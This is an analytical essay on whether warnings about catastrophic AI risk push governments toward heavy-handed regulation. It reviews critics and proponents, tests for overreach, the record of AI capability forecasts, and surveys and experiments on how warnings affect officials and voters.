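# Public alarm about AI and government regulation: whether safety warnings lead to heavy-handed rules

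## The worry, and what counts as heavy-handed regulation

People who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may frighten governments into rules that do more harm than they prevent. This became a political dispute in 2023, when, according to the British magazine New Humanist, hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. By that November, Britain had hosted a global summit on AI and the White House had issued an executive order on it.

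An AI safety argument is an argument that advanced AI could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, unless people develop it carefully. Such arguments usually rely on capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do now or will soon be able to do. A claim is an overstatement if it is stronger or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports, so a warning is not an overstatement merely because the harm never came.

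### Versions of the worry

The simplest complaint is that exaggerated claims lead to harsh rules. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, was early to make this complaint. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, borrowed the term "threat inflation" from scholars of American foreign policy, who use it for attempts to stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He urged policymakers to give up "fear-based appeals" and build on existing laws and norms. Others have also attacked the motives behind such claims. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, accused the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario of selling hyperbole to the public to justify "a heavy-handed regulatory agenda".

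This complaint needs a way to distinguish inflated alarm from justified alarm, and the terms it uses do not always provide one. For example, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, a definition that would also fit a fully justified alarm.

Thierer's favourite historical example shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning was a false alarm. In a post about his study, *Do We Need Global Government to Address AI Risk* (2023), he recalls Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons of war. Neither happened, and Russell plainly gave too little weight to other outcomes. But a warning is a false alarm only if the harm fails to occur even though nobody acted to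 prevent it, and states did act. Thierer reports that the world's nuclear arsenal fell from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he concedes that nobody can work out how much credit international agreements deserve.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the discussion of AI risk, has a version of the worry that does not depend on exaggeration. He told the British magazine UnHerd in November 2023 that he had begun to worry that "we might overshoot". He said that people move in herds, and that talk of AI could become so stigmatised that nobody dared say anything good about it, ending in something like a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before. In a fuller transcript, which appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he compares public fear to a "big wrecking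 ball" that nobody can steer finely. He reasons that if attitudes kept moving for several more years as they had in the past one, they would arrive roughly at a ban. Bostrom said yes when the interviewer asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, but moments later he put the right level of concern slightly above the current one. The passage was therefore not much of a recantation, though supporters of faster development circulated it as one.

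Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, fears that alarm about dangers such as AI could lead beyond bad laws to a world government. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview from October 2024, he discusses two early twentieth-century novels in which an Antichrist takes over the world, though neither writer explains why people let him. Thiel's explanation is fear of apocalyptic weapons, which hardly existed before 1945. He argues that to stop everyone on earth from programming a dangerous AI, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Nobody would want such a state in calm times, "but if you're scared enough", he says, they might accept it in exchange for safety. He thinks people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, and more about world government because so few do.

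The remedy that alarms Thiel appears in Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which says that a civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to survive certain inventions. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member who takes the risks seriously, calls it probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. Thierer expresses the same fear as Thiel in secular terms. He argues that authoritarian control over computing is a "very real" danger, which some policymakers are about to accept in exchange for protection from a hypothetical one.

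Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes a July 2026 essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe cast the Antichrist as a benevolent technocrat who appeals to existential risk, with AI safety researchers and climate campaigners as unwitting helpers. Lichtenberg observes that the portrait fits everyone who might regulate Thiel's investments, and that it leaves no way to discuss a particular regulation in good faith. Thiel's financial interest is the obvious objection, and it is a reason to check the argument, but it does not refute the argument. A harder problem is that nobody can test a prophecy about a world state. Past cases can be used to examine the essay's smaller claim, that frightened publics tolerate emergency powers they would otherwise refuse.

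Another complaint is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the leading firms instead of the public. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) notes how many of the people who wrote an influential white paper on regulating advanced AI had ties to OpenAI and Google. Thierer raises a different concern, that people who hear every new technology described as catastrophic will stop listening when a warning is true, in which case alarm leads to too little regulation.

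Some people who warn about AI reply that fearing it doesn't imply a fondness for government. In a forum post, *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares argues that even a strict libertarian can hold that a factory that covers a neighbour's child in lead dust should pay for the damage. By the same logic, an AI company that risks everyone's lives should pay everyone for that risk, and pay in advance, since nobody could collect after an extinction. If the company can't afford the premium, it should stop. Soares doubts that any society could run such a scheme, so he calls for a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, as a last resort that he does not expect to work. His argument shows that someone can fear AI without being fond of government. But the worry is about what governments do once they are afraid, and Soares ends by asking them for one of the strongest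 measures available.

The opposing view is that governments are far more likely to do too little than too much. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a reply to Bostrom from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI. Bensinger calls underreaction "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly", though he says the institute's leaders think never building human-level AI would also be a catastrophe. Mowshowitz adds that alarm will grow anyway as the systems improve, so if the people who understand the danger stay silent, officials will act on the wrong fears. This is the basis of the argument for early warning. Another researcher, Rob Miles, expects both errors at once, with governments taking dramatic measures that help little and failing to take simple ones that would help a lot.

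### Four tests for a heavy hand

"Heavy-handed" is more useful as a description of rules whose scope, burden or penalties exceed what the risk requires, or which a government imposes without clear criteria or appeal. Critics often use it to mean only "strict." New Humanist proposes that democratic law on AI needs public debate, openness to challenge, limited scope and reversibility. These criteria, along with the cost of compliance, can help judge whether a rule is heavy-handed.

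Scope means whom the rule covers. A rule about biological weapons might reasonably cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but it could not reasonably cover a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers. Burden includes money, delay and penalties, weighed against the harm the rule prevents. Estimates of burden can be very imprecise. For example, City Journal cites an economist's range of $4 billion to $177 billion for the cost of complying with existing AI regulation. Fairness of process depends on whether the government published its criteria, gave reasons, heard objections and allowed an appeal. Ease of reversal depends on whether the rule expires automatically or an ordinary vote can undo it.

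A rule that fails on scope, burden or process is heavy-handed. Being hard to reverse is a less serious fault in a rule that fits its risk, but it determines how long a mistake will last. Bostrom has this in mind when he speaks of a "permafrost" in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. New Humanist credits the European Union's AI Act with an elected parliament's consent, clear rules, a right to complain and a focus on high-risk uses. It faults the Act on reversal, because it provides for periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

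### From voluntary testing to a ban

Proposals for governing AI range from requests to prohibitions. In rough order of force:

| Measure | What the developer must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may invite outsiders to examine a model | Nothing |
| Disclosure | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Nothing in advance; it can punish silence or falsehood |
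| Mandatory audit | Let an independent examiner in | Refusal to undergo the audit |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or release | Any model without a licence |
| Power to block or recall | Withhold or withdraw a model on order | One particular model |
| Pause | Stop work above a set threshold for a limited time | All new models above the threshold |
| Ban | Stop, with no end date | The whole class of system |

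A transparency law is a law at the disclosure level. It makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't require them to get permission to release a model. Such laws have support on all sides of the debate. Toner calls transparency "everyone's favorite consensus recommendation" and distinguishes it and independent audits from the centralised control that critics object to. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which warns against "a cure which is worse than the disease", also favours disclosure rules.

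Agreement ends around licensing. Toner recalls that for some months in 2023, people focused on existential risk treated a licence for training frontier models as their standard recommendation. She helped run two workshops on the idea that August, and the conclusion was that it was not feasible, at least then. A pause requires even more regulatory apparatus. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a debate on the subject, reports rough agreement among participants that a successful government version would ban models above a threshold such as GPT-4's training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join. Smaller models would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one for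 medicines.

The table is ordered by how forceful each measure is, which is only loosely related to how heavy-handed it is. A disclosure law that required excessive paperwork from every small firm would fail the tests of scope and burden. A recall of one model, under published criteria and with a quick appeal, might pass all four tests. Even Thierer, who wants freedom to innovate as the default, accepts that autonomous weapons and some police uses of facial recognition may call for precautionary restrictions, because he considers those dangers concrete.

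Whether a strict measure is heavy-handed depends on the size of the risk, and estimates of that risk differ enormously. New Humanist reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, while the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom well below 1 percent. Suppose a licensing system would remove a tenth of whatever risk exists. On Amodei's upper figure, it would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 points on LeCun's. The cost of compliance would be the same either way, so the two could agree on what the system requires and still disagree about whether it is heavy-handed.

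In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that people should advocate a pause only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its costs, which she thinks include a greater risk of permanent global tyranny. That is a sensible demand, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since each side will judge the benefits by its own estimate of the danger. Scope and process are easier to judge from outside, because an observer with no opinion about extinction can still see whether an agency gave its reasons.

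### From a warning to a rule

For a warning to end in a harsh rule, several things have to happen in turn. Someone makes a capability claim, and enough of the public hears it, believes it and grows afraid. The fear then has to gain salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still vote on the price of housing. Politicians have to notice the fear and make time for it. Then they have to choose a measure that fails the tests when lighter ones are available. Once the rule exists or looks likely, its opponents may organise against it and the people who gave the warning, and this backlash can weaken the rule or block the next one.

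Each step can fail. If four successive steps each had a 70 percent chance of happening, given the ones before, the whole sequence would have about a 24 percent chance. Laboratories can also brief officials directly, and an official who already has the necessary powers can act without any public alarm, so evidence about public opinion has no bearing on this shorter route.

A warning that came before a rule did not necessarily cause it. The most difficult alternative explanation is progress in the technology itself. Bostrom told UnHerd that technical progress was "primarily responsible" for the sudden interest in AI risk, because people had seen how much each version of GPT improved on the last. If he is right, better models produced both the warnings and the political response, and the two would have risen together even if no legislator had read the warnings. Lobbying, anger about jobs that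 is unrelated to extinction, or a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem) can have the same effect.

A convincing case therefore requires evidence of what would have happened without the warning. This can't be observed directly, but it is fair to compare two governments that saw the same models and the same accidents and differed mainly in whether anyone pressed the warning on them. Drafts of the same bill from before and after a warning also make a fair comparison. If a threshold in a statute comes from a particular report, or a minister cites a particular briefing as the reason for an order, that is stronger evidence than timing alone. Experiments that randomly assign people to read a warning can isolate its effect on opinion, but they don't show whether a change in opinion leads to a statute.

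Critics who blame exaggeration must also show that the exaggerated part of the claim made the difference. If a sober account of the same model would have led to the same rule, the exaggeration was a fault but not the cause. The evidence should also include loud warnings that led to a mild rule or none, because anyone who starts from harsh laws and looks back for a frightening speech will nearly always find one.

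## How claims about AI capability reach officials, and how accurate they have been

Few officials can check claims about AI capability for themselves. Noveck (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that congressional committees have roughly 40 percent fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's own research, audit and budget offices have shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. Legislators therefore depend on outsiders, who differ in what they know, who checks them and what they stand to gain.

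### The channels

The developers of a model know the most about it and have the most to gain from what officials believe. Companies usually grade their own models in their safety reports. Under its 2023 framework, for example, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It could also change the framework, and in April 2025 it dropped one of the areas, persuasion. As a result, the research group Epoch AI could not settle a forecasting question about the persuasion rating when it reviewed a year of predictions in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

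Executives' essays go through even less procedure. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published one calling for "embedded third-party evaluators" and a slower pace of development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX supported him, but President Trump immediately rejected the idea. A GZERO Media commentary pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to describe their products as all-powerful. A slowdown would also suit companies that were struggling to finance and build data centres. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but an executive who was exaggerating what his models can do would have little reason to invite outside inspectors into his company.

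Private briefings are harder to judge because outsiders don't hear them. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had about three people working on Parliament in 2025 and early 2026. They started with no contacts there, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cyber security bill.

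A claim can change on its way to officials, as the record of a January 2026 debate in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) shows. Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, then quoted the statement in the 2023 open letter on extinction that reducing that risk "should be a global priority". He left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that ends the sentence, and said that in his opinion it should be *the* global priority. Open letters are easy to use in this way. They have to be short for many people to sign them, so they show what the signatories believe but give officials no evidence to examine.

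Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are the channel closest to officials. Their staff can run their own experiments on a model and have no product to sell, although finding danger helps an institute justify its budget. They have mostly tested models by agreement with the developers, which limits their access. They also keep some security findings secret, so legislators may receive a conclusion without the data behind it.

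Independent evaluators have a similar problem with access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and it guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration came from AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and based a new forecast largely on that figure. The paper reported METR's range, but a minister who hears only the forecast will not know how rough the original estimate was.

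Forecasts and scenarios spread more easily than test results because they tell a story. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, seems to have reached the White House within weeks. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian story, notes that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview that May. A story needs dates, and readers tend to remember them but forget the uncertainty around them. Predicting an early date brings forecasters attention but also puts their reputations at risk.

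Whistleblowers give up pay and position, so it is easy to believe they are sincere. When an Anthropic engineer resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, a colleague who agreed put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. The British magazine Prospect complained that journalists hardly asked where such a number came from and assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that these insiders believe what they say, but argues that they belong to a close community that has talked itself into the same conclusions. He calls that community a cult, which goes further than his evidence supports, but he is right that sincere people can be wrong. An insider may have seen test results that outsiders have not, and officials should want those results, but working at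 a laboratory does not give anyone similar access to the probability of extinction.

### What officials themselves believe

The best early evidence comes from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It received 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 in 2023, from separate random samples, so the results do not track the same people over time. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

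Between the survey's two waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause. The survey cannot separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

The officials' support for regulation depended on the measure. Across both years, 80 percent supported stricter data privacy rules and 72 percent supported rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but more opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar harms but disagreed about what to do, which suggests that party affects their choice of rules more than fear does. About half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. British MPs were no more confident at the time, with only 23 percent feeling that they understood what AI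 meant for citizens and society in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll.

More recent surveys are smaller or less direct. In March 2026, 40 members of Ohio's legislature answered an anonymous poll described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Federal regulation had the support of 73 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans, and Republicans leaned towards state regulation. Eight percent of Republicans, probably two people in a poll this small, wanted no regulation. Only 3 percent of respondents thought people should avoid AI. Congressional aides, who draft much of the legislation, also seem more interested in who should regulate AI than in whether to regulate it. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of aides favoured a combination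 of federal and state rules.

For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (2026), the journalist Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. She classified nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical. Mathur calls the method subjective. When she told members how she had classified them, anxious press officers for Democrats called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen members to "mixed". Her database therefore records how members want to appear, which may matter more for votes than what they privately believe. Neither the Ohio poll nor her database measures how likely legislators think an AI catastrophe is, the belief that extinction warnings are meant to change.

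### Testing claims about present models

How to check a claim about AI depends on the kind of claim. Researchers can test whether a present model helps novices make a virus by giving it to novices and watching what they do. A forecast that AI will outperform the best human researchers by the end of 2027 can't be tested today, but anyone can score it when the date arrives and look up the forecaster's earlier predictions in the meantime. Officials can only examine the reasoning behind a 10 percent probability of human extinction, because nobody can usefully score it. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to record it, and if it doesn't happen, that is consistent with both a 10 percent and a 0.1 percent probability.

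The standard example of an exaggerated claim about an existing model is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably prevented little, since two recent graduates had published their own replica in August. The warning was close to a false alarm, but it was less clearly an overstatement, because OpenAI had described misuses it thought possible and had called its decision an experiment that might be mistaken. The press was mostly responsible for portraying the model as "too dangerous to release".

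Claims about biological weapons are more serious. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model reached the "high" level if it could help an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave people with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear one. OpenAI raised its rating to high in 2025, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that models had come to offer non-experts meaningful help. But when OpenAI first applied the rating to a product that July, it called the step a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. An official could easily mistake the rating for a finding that the model had this ability, when it was a decision to add safeguards under uncertainty.

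*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half were allowed to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so filtering cannot explain the results.

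Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

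Only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. The trial is strong evidence against the claim that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a capable maker of viruses, but it provides hardly any evidence against a modest boost. It also doesn't show what later models can do, or what people with some training could do with them.

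### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, most clearly in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", generalists with excellent prediction records. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated AI's performance on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Officials who relied on the most cautious forecasts in 2022 would have been unprepared for this progress.

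People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI checked predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers and worried about AI. Their median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test, too high on a programming test, and far too low on revenue. They expected three leading companies to be earning $16 billion a year, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Their largest overestimate was of public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

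Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have published their forecasts for years, so readers can trace their errors in both directions. The table gives the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for the last row, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

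| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |

When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered 2027 the most likely year for some milestones, but their medians were later. If a forecaster gives an event a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and smaller chances in each of many later years, 2027 is the most likely single year, but the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, comes later. Newspapers confused the two when the AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts at the end of 2025. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* described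 a delay of about three years. The AI Futures Project objected that such reports had compared the old most likely year with a different statistic from the new model. The three-year figure happened to be about right, because Kokotajlo's median had moved by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by roughly three and a half.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had described. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and in April it moved its forecast dates earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier again in August.

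The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will likely bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by November. Readers have reason to check the modelling, because Lifland and colleagues also want a pause in frontier development and the new date makes that request more urgent. The group published the modelling quickly and says it may contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the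 change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

The companies also make forecasts, which can be harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by an outside safety researcher in late 2025, notes that some of Anthropic's statements suggest a probability above one half and others sound weaker. The researcher gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance and expected it to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. But he also expected AI to only about double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies by early 2027. If METR is right that the overall pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled by November 2026, mostly because of AI, that forecast was probably too cautious.

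### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that nobody can give one for an estimate of existential risk such as 10 percent.

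They consider how a forecaster might defend such a number. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because physics connects the many small impacts they have observed to the rare large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

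They argue that a good track record would not help either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated fears of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of every event, and another is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent. Their forecasts differ only on the roughly one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 percent, and their scores on those events differ very little. Under the common logarithmic rule, the gap averaged over all events is on the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand. Random variation in the scores would hide a gap that small until each forecaster had made on the order of a hundred million predictions. Someone could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1 percent, overstating it ten-thousandfold, and still have an excellent record.

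Officials may also misread estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates and not restrict AI development.

Later results from the tournament support part of this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy so far is little help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists. But Narayanan and Kapoor also said that if officials must trust anyone's forecasts, they should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions that have since been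 settled.

The most developed reply is *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) by Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus. She argues that officials will hear claims about the future in any case, and that words such as "negligible" are even easier to misread than numbers. Numbers can also show how beliefs respond to events. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, expert commentators disagreed widely, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This example is a good defence of forecasting but a weaker defence of extinction estimates, because the Ukraine question was answered within months. Her stronger suggestion is to ask forecasters which earlier events would change their minds, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the power grid. Officials could watch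 for those events and decide in advance how to respond.

Her best objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on an estimate of their own when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. She asks by how much. A commenter on their essay made the same point more simply, arguing that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That principle is respectable in a liberal democracy, but it concerns who should bear the harm from a mistake, and the unreliability of the numbers does not establish it, so a government that accepts everything they say about forecasting still has to decide what to do about a danger it cannot measure.

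## What warnings do to public opinion

Most voters are even less able than officials to check a claim about AI, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who make it. A warning can change whether voters believe the risk is real, how important they consider the issue, and which rules they support. These can change separately, so a politician can't tell from voters' fear alone whether it will affect how they vote or what they want done about the risk.

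Voters can believe that AI threatens humanity without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from the early summer of 2026. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all voters polled, cared more about at least two other issues.

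Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls taken before *Roe v. Wade* was overturned gave little sign of how much its end would hurt Republicans. Another possibility is that many people who tell pollsters extinction is likely do not believe it the way they believe their rent will go up. In either case, a warning may have little political effect if it only makes more people give that answer.

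### Experiments on warnings

The best evidence on belief comes from experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

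The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which participants in every group worried about much more. But people can report two worries in a questionnaire more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories, so the experiments don't rule out that warnings about catastrophe distract the press or legislators from present harms. The experiments also measured concern, which is very different from support for a law.

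The closest evidence on whether warnings change support for policy is about jobs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. A message about extinction might not have the same effect, and neither message would necessarily increase support for a ban.

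### One evening at Harvard

One survey covered people who heard the full argument at a public event. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and 89 answered the same questions before and after.

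The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, rose from 50 to 70 percent. The rise looks large because respondents chose among seven ranges and these figures are midpoints. The median moved up by one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expected governments to step in could give a high estimate and still be fairly hopeful.

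The survey had no control group, such as similar people who answered the same questions twice, an hour apart, and heard a talk on another subject in between. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the argument and how much from social pressure, which Kestin and Soares acknowledge as a possibility. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation, and outside news is also unlikely because so little time passed. The evening probably changed the answers some people gave, but it is unknown whether they still held those views a week later.

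The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before anyone spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same sentence. The audience's median estimate of the risk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey therefore can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have attended. They might be harder to persuade, or their views might change more because the argument was new to them.

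There is some support for the second possibility. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The 32 who had heard a great deal moved by 3 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to establish a trend. Warnings seem to change people's estimates most the first time they hear them, perhaps because newcomers are more open to argument or more sensitive to the mood of a room.

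### Fear, trust and support for rules

In surveys of the general public, people who see more risk in AI also want stricter rules. Bullock and colleagues analysed the 2023 AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), which questioned 1,099 American adults from May to July that year. They measured perceived risk by how strongly respondents agreed, on a seven-point scale, with four statements about harm to themselves, to Americans, to future generations and to humanity's survival. They then estimated how well perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning certain kinds, including AI smarter than humans, controlling for demographics and several kinds of trust.

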